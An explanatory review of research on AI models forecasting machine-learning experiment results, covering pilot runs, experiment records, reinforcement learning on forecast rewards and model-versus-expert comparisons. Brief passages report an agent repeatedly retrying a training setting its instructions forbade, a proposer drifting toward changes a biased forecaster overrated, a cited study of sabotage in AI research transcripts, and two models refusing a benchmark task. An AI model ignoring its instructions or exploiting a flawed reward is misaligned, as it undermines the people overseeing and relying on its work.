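These pairs may overstate the value of a pilot run. The correct answer in each pair was the program that led to the higher test score, counting all later programs built on it. But the old searches had built mostly on programs that scored well at first, so those programs had more chances to lead to a high score. A pilot run reveals that early advantage, which a forecaster otherwise has to guess from the code.

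Pilots also take time away from full runs during a search. The agent with pilots therefore progressed slowly early in the 24 hours and overtook the others only later. Foster and colleagues kept the five-minute limit for this reason, and they used no pilots when the agent was only fixing a bug.

The model tended to stop pilots early and leave much of its time unused, so the team told it that it had 45 minutes when it actually had five. After each pilot, a second call to the language model either proposed the most informative next experiment or ended the trial. Accuracy fell without either of these measures, and fell sharply when the pilots had no GPU.

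When the models only read, they also chose more accurately if their written reasoning cited past scores. They were correct 65.1% of the time when it cited none and 81.2% of the time when it cited five or more. They were correct 64.7% of the time when their reasoning discussed a program's architecture and 67.3% when it didn't. The analysis doesn't show that citing scores caused the better choices, since pairs with many relevant earlier programs may have been easier.

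### Shortcuts that make a pilot misleading

A full program can't finish in five minutes, so the agent cut it down. It trained for fewer passes through the data, combined fewer models, used smaller batches or tested on a single split of the data. Most of these shortcuts went with higher accuracy, but Foster and colleagues found several that did not:

- **Dropping the learning-rate schedule.** The learning rate is the size of each update to the model, and a schedule changes it during training. Without the schedule, accuracy fell sharply.
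- **Simplifying data augmentation.** Augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as flipped images. Removing or simplifying it also caused a sharp fall.
- **Training on a sample of the data.** Pilots that used the full dataset gave more reliable comparisons.
- **Repeating the test on several splits.** This should reduce noise, but the extra runs often hit the time limit, so accuracy did not consistently improve.

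The first two shortcuts remove something that many of the better programs relied on. If program A beats program B because A uses augmentation, a pilot without augmentation leaves out A's advantage.

Researchers who train large language models face the same problem when they use small models to choose training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets. The ranking of datasets from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at one billion parameters for about 80% of pairs, using about 2% of the compute. Fitting curves to results from several sizes and extrapolating them did no better.

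A small run can also reverse the true order. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset, one with more duplicates removed than the other. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which version was better. They explain this with the effect of a single training step on the validation loss, the model's error on data it hasn't trained on:

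Δℓ_val ≈ −η ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ.

Here η is the learning rate, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the training data, and H (not the list of records above) describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how well a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss. The second term grows with the square of η, so at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh the first and change which dataset looks better.

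Their remedy is to train the small models at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. At a learning rate 30 times lower than usual, the small model performed poorly, but its ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset.

When the candidates are changes to the model itself, thorough tuning may be the better remedy. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are much more sensitive to their hyperparameters than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They saw no clear trend across model sizes with 4 or 16 settings per size, and needed 256 to estimate the trend accurately. A language model that tries one or two settings in five minutes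 could easily reject a good change because it was poorly tuned.

### Reading first, then running

Reading records takes less time than running a pilot, so a forecaster could run pilots only when the records don't answer the question. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, built an agent that works this way. It turns each earlier experiment into a short lesson on when the finding applies, what happened and what this implies for the use of future resources. For a new idea, it retrieves the relevant lessons and judges whether they are enough. If not, it identifies the missing information and designs a pilot of at most 120 seconds to get it.

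On 25 machine learning research topics, the agent scored 0.674, compared with 0.596 for the best of three other agents. Its score fell to 0.565 without pilot runs and to 0.506 without past experience. It fell only to 0.649 when the agent stored the original records without the written lessons. A language model assigned these scores by grading the code, its execution and the conclusions, so they don't measure how often the agent chose the right experiment. The agent started each topic with an empty library, so even records from a single project can be useful.

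An agent that has a record of past results may not use it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that tested training for 100 epochs (full passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions said that this caused overfitting and should not be tried again. Each time, the agent argued that the circumstances were different.

### Failed experiments become worth storing

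Experiment records can supply the failed results that published papers mostly leave out. Wang and colleagues recommend recording experiments that brought no improvement, along with the details of the setting. Without those details, the Muon results would have been misleading. These records can also help train a proposer.

However, Wang and colleagues never removed the failures from the prompt, so they did not test how much the failures contribute. Hanchun Wang (2026) tested this in another field, the numerical solution of physics equations, in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*. A separate agent turned each failed attempt into a short record with fixed categories for the kind of failure, its scope and what to do next. The research agent then had to accept or reject each record, with a reason, before it proposed an experiment.

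Agents given no records solved none of three new problems. With 15 records of successes they solved one, and with 43 records of failures they solved all three. Methods that had succeeded before did not always work on a new equation, and the records of failures showed where those methods would fail. Three problems are far too few to measure the size of the effect, and the agents given failures also had nearly three times as many records as those given successes.

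*Dream-RSI* (2026) replays completed searches to test different search strategies, such as trying more branches in parallel or stopping earlier, without running new experiments. The replay can only follow branches that the original search explored.

### What the records cost

The comparison over eight rounds leaves out the compute used to produce the starting records. An average run in the OLMo3-100M setting takes about 18 GPU-hours, so the 24 runs in each search would take about 430. The 244 starting records from the same setting would take about 4,400, or about ten times as much. If the 244 records from other settings came equally from all four, they would take about 16,500 GPU-hours, because three of those settings use more compute per run.

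The comparison counts only gains found in the 24 new runs, but a researcher who did 244 runs in the same setting would also have the best improvement found among them. The comparison therefore does not show that collecting records and then searching beats searching for longer.

The tradeoff is better when experiments that need little compute inform ones that need a lot. Of the five pretraining settings, Qwen3 needed the most compute per run, at 117 GPU-hours, and records from the other four settings cut regret on Qwen3 by 78%. By the same calculation, producing those 244 records took about as much compute as 89 Qwen3 runs. Few projects would save that many runs, but many projects can use the same records. A group that has already run the experiments for other reasons only needs to store the results and have a model read them.

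Records may save time more than they improve the final result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on a series of related tasks, with and without their files and conversation from earlier tasks. Each task usually had a 30-minute limit. A quarter of the way through a task, the agents that kept their records were ahead by 24 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline they led by 1.2 points on average, and three of the five were no longer ahead. The agents that started afresh could catch up because each attempt took little time. When a run takes days, a project may end while the advantage is still large.

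### Who has the records

Wang and colleagues warn that better forecasts could concentrate advantages in organizations with large archives of experiments. A leading AI company has run many more experiments than it has published, including some at sizes that few others can afford. If access to these private records improves forecasts more than a better model does, the company will have an advantage that others can't get by renting the same model.

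The results over eight rounds suggest that this advantage is limited. Records from other settings produced about three-quarters as much improvement as records from the same setting (11.6% against 15.8%). A shared public archive could therefore give outsiders much of the benefit, at least for small models trained in similar ways, like these. Nobody has tested whether records from small models improve forecasts for models thousands of times larger, or whether pretraining records help with post-training.

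Private archives also lack results for the experiments a laboratory decided not to run, and more data of the same kind will not fill that gap. *AI needs science's search history*, an essay from Air Street Press, an investor's blog, points out that a laboratory that considers five experiments and runs one learns the result of only that one. A forecaster given such an archive has few results for the kinds of idea the laboratory tends to reject, and so has little evidence on whether rejecting them was right. Using a forecaster to choose the runs would make this worse, because the ideas it ranked low would not be run and there would be no results to correct its ranking. The essay proposes running the second choice from time to time and storing the result.

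## Training a model on forecast results instead of real ones

Besides helping decide which candidates to run, forecasters can help train a better proposer through reinforcement learning. The proposer writes several proposals for the same task, each proposal receives a reward, and training adjusts the proposer's weights to make proposals with above-average rewards more likely. The obvious reward for a proposal is the gain it produces in a real run.

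Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, trained a model to propose research ideas, using scores from actually running them. In one experiment, it wrote 128 ideas at a time for improving the training of a small language model. Each idea ran on eight GPUs, so scoring one batch in parallel took 1,024 GPUs. After 68 rounds, the average idea had improved but the best idea in each batch had not. By then, 119 of the 128 ideas were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start.

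Real runs are also expensive. Lin and colleagues give the example of 100 updates to the proposer's weights, each using eight proposals for each of 32 research situations. Running all 25,600 proposals, at 45 B200 GPU-hours each, would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

### Replacing most runs with forecasts

Lin and colleagues' system, LM2LM, uses three language models. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, is an open-weight model and the only one of the three that the system trains. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol forecasts the gains from the proposals, and GPT-6 Astra turns the proposals into code.

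The tasks are to improve the pretraining recipes of small language models from eight families. Four families predict the next token, and four are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in. The proposer can change the architecture, the optimizer or the training objective, but not the model's size, its data or the amount of training.

The team first ran 100 proposals and put the measured gains in the forecaster's prompt, as Wang and colleagues did with their experiment records. The proposer then reads a task, along with up to eight earlier experiments on it, and writes eight proposals. The forecaster predicts the gain of each, ĝ, which the system converts to a reward:

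r = ĝ/τ, limited to the range from −6 to 6.

For each task, the scale τ is the larger of the reference system's standard deviation between seeds and a measure of how widely recent forecasts on the task vary. Dividing by τ stops tasks with large gains from dominating the training, and the limits stop extreme forecasts from dominating it. If τ is 0.005 bits per byte, a predicted gain of 0.01 gives a reward of 2, while a predicted gain of 0.1 gives the upper limit of 6 instead of 20.

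Some proposals get a low reward even if their forecast is high. A proposal that GPT-6 Astra can't implement gets −6. One that repeats the reference system or an earlier experiment gets one point less than the worst valid proposal in its group of eight. Valid proposals get a small bonus if few others in the group try the same kind of change, which should discourage the proposer from settling on one or two ideas. Training then compares each reward with the group's average.

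The proposer also needs training on many different research situations, but 100 records provide only a few. The system therefore adds earlier proposals to the histories given to the proposer, using their forecast gains in place of measured ones.

Three times during the 96 training steps, Lin and colleagues ran 31 to 38 of the proposals that the forecaster rated highest and added the results to the forecaster's prompt. They call this calibration, although it corrects the forecasts as well as the confidence attached to them. In total, LM2LM used 200 real runs and about 25,000 forecasts.

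### Results on new tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the proposers on ten tasks with model sizes or training budgets that were not in the training set. They combined these tasks with different histories of real results to make 78 research situations. Each proposer wrote four proposals for each situation, and the team ran them.

The table gives the mean gain and the share of proposals that made the model worse. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte for ordinary models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

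| Proposer | Ordinary models: gain | Ordinary models: harmful | Diffusion models: gain | Diffusion models: harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained, with 300 records | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained with LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

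LM2LM had the highest mean gains on ordinary models, but it beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 51.7% of the 60 situations, and GPT-6 Sol without records in 56.7%. Most of its lead came from the Qwen3 family, which supplied 12 of the 60. Without that family, its mean gain was 4.42, compared with 3.09 for GPT-6 Sol without records. The 60 situations come from only seven tasks, so they are far from independent. On NanoChat, LM2LM's proposals made the model slightly worse on average, and GPT-6 Sol with records did better than LM2LM in all 17 situations.

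The harmful proposals, 39.2% of the total, matter less to a researcher who can run all four proposals and keep the best. The best of LM2LM's four proposals had a mean gain of 23.40 on ordinary models, compared with 11.27 for GPT-6 Sol with records.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B directly on the 300 recorded proposals lowered its mean gain on ordinary models to −12.19. Fine-tuning it on only the 114 that had worked lowered the gain to −22.95. A few hundred results seem too few to train a model by imitation, but enough for a forecaster to use in scoring thousands of new proposals.

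### What the training cost

LM2LM's real runs and forecasts cost about $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 needed to produce 300 records. At the paper's prices, the forecasts made up less than $900 of the $40,100, or under four cents each. Training the proposer cost another $16,100, bringing the total to $56,100.

On ordinary models, GPT-6 Sol did no better with the 300 records than without them, and much worse with 100 to 200, so the saving is less significant than it appears. Records that improve a model's forecasts do not necessarily improve its proposals. For ordinary models, the natural alternative to LM2LM is therefore GPT-6 Sol with no records, which requires no experiments. Spending the $56,100 raises the mean gain from 6.51 to 17.06, and is most worthwhile if many projects will use the trained proposer.

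To test transfer to an unseen family, the team trained another proposer without any Qwen3 tasks or records. Its mean gain on Qwen3 was 53.72, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records from the other families and 20.19 without records. The proposer trained on Qwen3 reached 67.58, so most of the advantage over GPT-6 Sol transferred. This test used 12 situations from two tasks, and LM2LM beat GPT-6 Sol in 62.5% of them. The Qwen3 tasks also use the same training data and evaluation as the OLMo-3 tasks that remained in the training set, so they were not entirely new to the proposer.

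In the main experiment, the proposer learned to switch OLMo-3 models to an optimizer that, like Muon, orthogonalises its updates. The share of its OLMo-3 proposals with this change rose from 7% to 78%. On the test tasks, the same change improved every Qwen3 model the proposer tried it on, which suggests how a skill could transfer. The proposer also learned not to suggest the change for NanoChat, where it does harm.

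### How the highest forecast selects for error

The candidate with the highest forecast tends to be one that the forecaster has overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose eight proposals all have a real gain of zero, and each forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the eight forecasts will be about 1.4 points on average.

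If the real gains also vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest forecast averages about 2.0 points, and that proposal's real gain averages about 1.0. Choosing it is still better than choosing at random, but on average half of the predicted gain is error.

When a researcher uses a forecast to choose an experiment and then runs it, the result shows any error in the forecast after a single run. Training a model on forecasts is riskier because most of the experiments it proposes are never run, so their forecasts are never checked. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of proposals, but if the forecasts consistently overestimate the benefit of one kind of change, the model learns to propose that change more often.

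Suppose 70% of proposals make change A, whose real and forecast gains are both +1. The other 30% make change B, which has a real gain of −1.5 but a forecast gain of +1.2. Training on these forecasts favours B. If B's share rises to 80%, the average forecast gain rises from 1.06 to 1.16, while the average real gain falls from 0.25 to −1.

Lin and colleagues express this by splitting the average real gain, on the same scale as the rewards, into two parts:

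E[g] = E[r] + E[g − r].

Here g is the real gain, r is the forecast, and the averages are over the current proposer's proposals. The first term is the predicted gain and the second is the forecaster's bias. In the example, the sum changes from 1.06 − 0.81 = 0.25 to 1.16 − 2.16 = −1.00. Training increases the first term, but only running some of the proposals provides information about the second.

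### A forecaster that became worse than chance

To measure this problem, Lin and colleagues trained a second proposer with a forecaster that kept its original 100 records. They extended both proposers' training to 128 steps and added a fourth round of real runs for LM2LM. At several points, they ran each proposer's proposals for the 60 test situations with ordinary models and compared the results with the forecasts.

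With fixed records, the forecaster's pairwise accuracy fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, well below chance. Among proposals with an above-average forecast for their group, the share that were actually below average rose from 18% to 55%, so by then training was pushing the proposer in the wrong direction more often than not. With updated records, pairwise accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%.

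Similarity between later proposals can't alone explain the drop to 37%, because proposals that are harder to tell apart would only bring accuracy down towards 50%. In a more direct test, the forecaster scored the same LM2LM proposals with the old and the updated records. At step 96, its accuracy was 46% with the old records and 61% with the updated ones.

For example, none of the original records covered a certain change to the number of tokens NanoChat processes in each update. The forecaster gave this change a reward of about +1, but its real gain on the same scale was about −1.5. At first, the change appeared in about 30% of each proposer's NanoChat training proposals. With fixed records, that share rose to 79% by step 64. With LM2LM, the first round of real runs included seven proposals with the change, and five of them made results worse. The forecaster then gave the change a reward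 of −1.66, and its share fell to 8%.

The choice of which proposals to run also mattered. The team compared three ways of using 200 real runs, all with the same first 100 records:

| How the team chose the other 100 runs | Mean gain on ordinary models |
| --- | --- |
| Highest forecasts among current proposals, in three rounds | 17.06 |
| Random records, added before training | 14.76 |
| Random choice among current proposals, in three rounds | 10.84 |

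The second row shows that a proposer can improve a great deal over 96 steps without fresh runs if the forecaster starts with enough records. Bad luck may explain much of the low figure in the third row. The first random batch included a replacement for part of OLMo-3's attention mechanism that happened to work on one task. After reading that record, the forecaster began to reward the change, which eventually appeared in 53% of the proposals for the OLMo-3 test situations, where it made results worse on average. The drop on OLMo-3 is large enough to explain the whole gap between 17.06 and 10.84.

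Running the top-rated proposals corrects overestimates but not underestimates. If the forecaster wrongly gives a good change a low score, the team is unlikely to run it, and the proposer learns to avoid it.

### Correcting scores when a tenth of the runs are real

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) describes WMRL, an earlier system that uses far more real runs. WMRL trains agents to write programs for Kaggle-style contests, where each run can take at most 20 minutes. The forecaster is a copy of the agent's base model with no further training, and it reads no experiment records. WMRL also runs about 10% of the groups of programs for real.

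Yang and colleagues treat each forecast as the real score plus a bias and random noise. They prove an upper bound on how far below the best possible average score a model trained on such forecasts can end up. One term in the bound is proportional to the square of the largest bias and does not shrink with longer training.

WMRL uses the real scores to correct both kinds of error. It fits a curve that converts forecasts to real scores, so if programs with a forecast of 0.8 score 0.5 on average, it replaces 0.8 with 0.5. The agent also learns directly from the programs that ran, which count for more when the forecasts are less accurate.

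The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter agent on contests outside its training set. Each score is the average percentage of leaderboard entries the agent beat. DSBench and MLE-Dojo are both collections of contests.

| Source of the training reward | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Forecasts only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
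| WMRL | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Training on forecasts alone produced more than half of the improvement that training on real runs did. WMRL scored higher than training on real runs and used 3.4 times less compute. Without the two corrections, the same mixture of forecasts and real runs scored 16.8 and 29.5, below training on real runs alone. The theory compares WMRL with training on forecasts alone, so it does not explain why WMRL would beat training on real runs, and that advantage could be due to chance.

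WMRL's conversion curve never decreases, so it can change the sizes of the forecasts but can't reverse their order. The proof assumes that bias also distorts the scores without reversing their order. Lin and colleagues' fixed forecaster violated that assumption because it ranked most pairs the wrong way round, which no such curve can correct. Adding new records can correct the ranking, because they change what the forecaster predicts for each kind of proposal. The programs that WMRL actually runs give it some protection, because they continue to train the agent when the forecasts are poor.

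That protection is expensive when each experiment takes a long time. Running 10% of the 25,600 proposals in Lin and colleagues' example would take about 115,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $1.6 million. LM2LM ran less than 1% of its proposals.

### Forecasts that get worse without any training

*Rehearse* found that forecasts became less accurate late in a search, even though nobody had trained the proposer on them. The judge compares pairs of proposed changes from recorded searches and gives a verdict only if it picks the same change whichever one it sees first. When it was given no past results, 82.8% of its verdicts were correct early in a search, compared with 56.9% once the search had accepted three or more improvements. The share of pairs with a verdict rose from 76% to 85%.

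The fall must have another cause, because the proposer had not learned to exploit the judge's errors. Each accepted change moves the program further from its starting point, and the remaining choices become harder. In the recorded searches, 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds, compared with 43% from the sixth round on. Similar causes may explain some of the decline in the accuracy of Lin and colleagues' fixed forecaster, but they would not readily explain why it fell below chance.

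Showing the judge the full search history, much as LM2LM shows its forecaster every record, raised its accuracy late in the search to only 70.8%. Showing it just the past attempts most similar to each candidate raised that accuracy to 83.5%, but adding the reasons for past failures lowered it to 80.6%. These tests did not use GPT-6 Sol, which may handle a long list better.

A rule that simply avoided changes resembling past failures was right on only 47.8% of the late pairs it decided. In one search, lowering the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from 0.2 to 0.15 made the model worse, but raising it to 0.35 in three steps helped at each step.

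In live searches of 100 runs each on NanoChat, an agent that wrote one idea at a time improved the score by 7.1% on average. Writing five ideas and running the first gave 6.9%, so extra ideas didn't help without a way to choose between them. Running the idea the judge preferred gave 8.4%, and adding the memory of similar attempts gave 10.7%. The full method also did better on average in an image-recognition task and a time-series forecasting task, finishing ahead in nine of ten paired searches.

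## Further comparisons with experts, in other sciences and on a fixed compute budget

These searches all compare one automated method with another, so they do not show whether a model chooses experiments better than a researcher would. Wen and colleagues found that their system beat 25 NLP experts, but on only 45 pairs of ideas. Researchers in other sciences have run larger trials comparing models with experts, and a benchmark from October 2026 gives researchers and models the same machine learning problems and the same amount of computing.

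Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. He says that conditional questions, about what would happen if something else happened first, remain a challenge. Forecasting an experiment also means answering a conditional question, namely what the score would be if someone made a certain change.

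### Telling a real abstract from an altered one

The best-known early trial is BrainBench, which Ken Luo and colleagues at University College London published in 2024. Each question shows two versions of a neuroscience paper's abstract, the original and one with different results that still makes sense. Experts wrote 200 of the altered versions and GPT-4 wrote 100. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that language models picked the original 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The top fifth of the experts reached 66.2%. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* gives 86% for BrainGPT, a model with extra training on neuroscience papers.

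The models were small by today's standards, and some had only 7 billion parameters. They could do well because the task is much easier than forecasting an experiment. Guessing gets half the questions right, and both options already contain a complete set of results, so the model doesn't have to generate possible outcomes. The test compared how well the model predicted the text of each option, which is close to what language models are trained to do.

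The opening sentences of an abstract can also hint at which result is real. Researchers write them after they know the result and usually choose background that leads up to it, so an altered result may fit slightly less well. The models did best when they could connect the results with the background and methods. This may reflect real understanding of neuroscience, but hints in the background could have the same effect. A description written before an experiment would not contain such hints.

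### Predicting results in physics, biology and chemistry

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this help. Its 405 questions, half in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry, are based on experiments in papers published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements, and asks what the researchers found. About 40% are multiple choice, with three or four options. Another 28% ask for a number, which has to fall within a range set by a specialist. The rest ask for an answer in words, which Gemini 3 Pro graded against expert-written criteria. The models could not search the web.

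Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, none had helped write the questions, and each answered questions in their own specialty. Both results are low, since someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score 10–13%. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are about a year old, so current models may do better.

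The experts were far better than the models at identifying which questions they could answer. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time on those they gave the highest. Since their overall accuracy was about 20%, they can have given the highest rating to no more than about a fifth of the questions. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence predicted their accuracy no better.

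An expert could therefore identify a few experiments that hardly need to be run, while a model's forecasts would all look equally trustworthy. Experts may also be able to judge whether to trust a model's prediction even when they can't predict the result themselves, because the models were more accurate on questions that experts had rated as feasible.

The models in BrainBench did seem to be more accurate when they were more confident, as did ForeCritic on familiar tasks. In both cases, the researchers calculated confidence from the model's internal probabilities. Sehwag and colleagues instead asked the models to state their confidence as a number, partly because those probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the researchers measured confidence.

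The models' accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average when they read relevant facts that experts had selected from earlier papers. It usually fell when the models wrote their own background notes first.

### Social science, and web pages that sell

Models have done better at predicting how people respond to experiments. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

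A much broader test appeared in *Nature* in November 2026. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 469 measured effects and almost 120,000 participants. They got forecasts from GPT-4 indirectly, by describing an imaginary participant, showing the model the message that real participants had seen, and asking how this person would answer the survey. The predicted effect of a message was the difference between the average answers with and without it.

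These predictions were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, reports a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. Accuracy stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain the accuracy. In a second collection, made up of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

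GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology notes that its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The overestimate would not matter to someone choosing the best of several messages, but a researcher who used the forecast to plan a study would recruit only about a quarter of the participants needed, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

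Experts can also agree with one another and still be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) covers A/B tests, in which a company shows different visitors two versions of a web page and measures which works better. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the winners of 50 such tests and were right 48.5% of the time. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. The practitioners' ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with each other, so the 15 of them were equivalent to only about 15/(1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8 independent opinions, and adding more experts with the same beliefs about web design would hardly have helped.

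A language model that could decline to answer did at least as well as the practitioners. It answered half of the tests, and on those its agreement with the real outcomes was 0.31 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.56), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The practitioners' agreement was −0.03, but they had to predict the outcomes of nearly all the tests, including those the model skipped.

Trials in which machine learning researchers forecast experiments in their own field are rare and small. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), a few researchers and ten AI models forecast the results of six experiments before anyone ran them, and both groups were often wrong.

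### Forty hours on one chip

Besides forecasting results, a researcher choosing experiments has to think of them, decide their order and work out what each result means. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models do all of this compared with experts. They call this skill experimental research taste. It doesn't include choosing a problem, because TasteVal gives everyone the same problems.

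TasteVal has eight tasks, including selecting training data, pretraining and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in training data, but they published one they decided not to use. This task provides about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, ranging from 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin to 12 million of Zulu. The goal is to select 500 million tokens so that a small language model, trained on them by a fixed program, predicts text in all nine languages as well as possible.

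The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes an experiment only in words, such as giving each language an equal share of the 500 million tokens and repeating the Zulu and Basque text until their shares are full. A separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, so a model can't score well just because it programs well. The Coder runs the program on one H100 chip and reports the results, which the Researcher reads before designing the next experiment.

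A separate model checks every description before the Coder gets it, and rejects any that dictate the code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Another model checks that the Coder's reports contain no advice. The Researcher receives its score on validation data, but the final result depends on a hidden test set.

Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Only time when the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the 120-hour total is the only limit on how long the Researcher can think.

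Twenty-four experts did the same tasks with the same Coder and limits. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had research experience related to their task. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

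Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs alone, to check whether splitting the work makes models perform worse. Opus 4.8 did about equally well either way.

### Comparing compute at the same score

Suppose the best expert on a task finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 GPU-hours, and a model first reaches 1.0 after 20. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If a weaker model finishes with 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert had reached 0.6 after 10, the weaker model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The comparison uses the final score of whichever attempt did worse, because both attempts reached that score.

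A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. Half as many chips would not necessarily be enough, because each experiment can start only after the results of the previous one are in.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released since 2023, with six attempts per task, and took a geometric mean over attempts and tasks. The direct comparison can't measure progress beyond the experts' best score, so they compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result. The table gives some of the results. In the last column, 0 is the score of a deliberately simple solution and 1 is the best expert's final score.

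| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
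| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5's advantage over the experts is statistically significant, but it could be anywhere from 15% to more than fourfold. Multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so a different set of eight tasks could have given quite a different average. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven hardly changes their results.

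The baseline is demanding because it takes the best of about three experts on each task, while a model's result is the average of six attempts. Opus 5.5 would therefore beat a typical expert by more. However, the intervals treat the experts' results as fixed, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few experts. The experts may also have needed time to get used to the set-up. The checker rejected 5.6 of their descriptions per attempt, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and rejections became much rarer as the experts went on. A rejected description uses no chip time, so this may not have hurt their scores much.

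An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, and an expert's cost $9,123, most of it salary.

### Fast growth in one measure, slow growth in the other

The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.0. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

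A small lead in score can mean a large saving in time, because progress on a task slows as an attempt goes on. If an expert gains only a few per cent in the last 20 of the 40 hours, a model needs to be only slightly better to reach the expert's final score in half the time. Opus 5.5 finished 14% above the experts, which was enough for a multiplier of 2.30.

The shape of these curves may also explain part of the acceleration. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, final scores rose by a factor of 3.2 and the multiplier by a factor of about 9. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, final scores rose by a factor of only 1.6, but the multiplier still rose by a factor of about 8. A given improvement in score therefore corresponded to a much larger saving in compute in the later period, probably because the models had reached the level at which further gains are slow. The saving is real, but the 3-month doubling time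 may depend as much on these tasks as on how quickly models are improving.

### Forecasting the scores of 1,173 experiments

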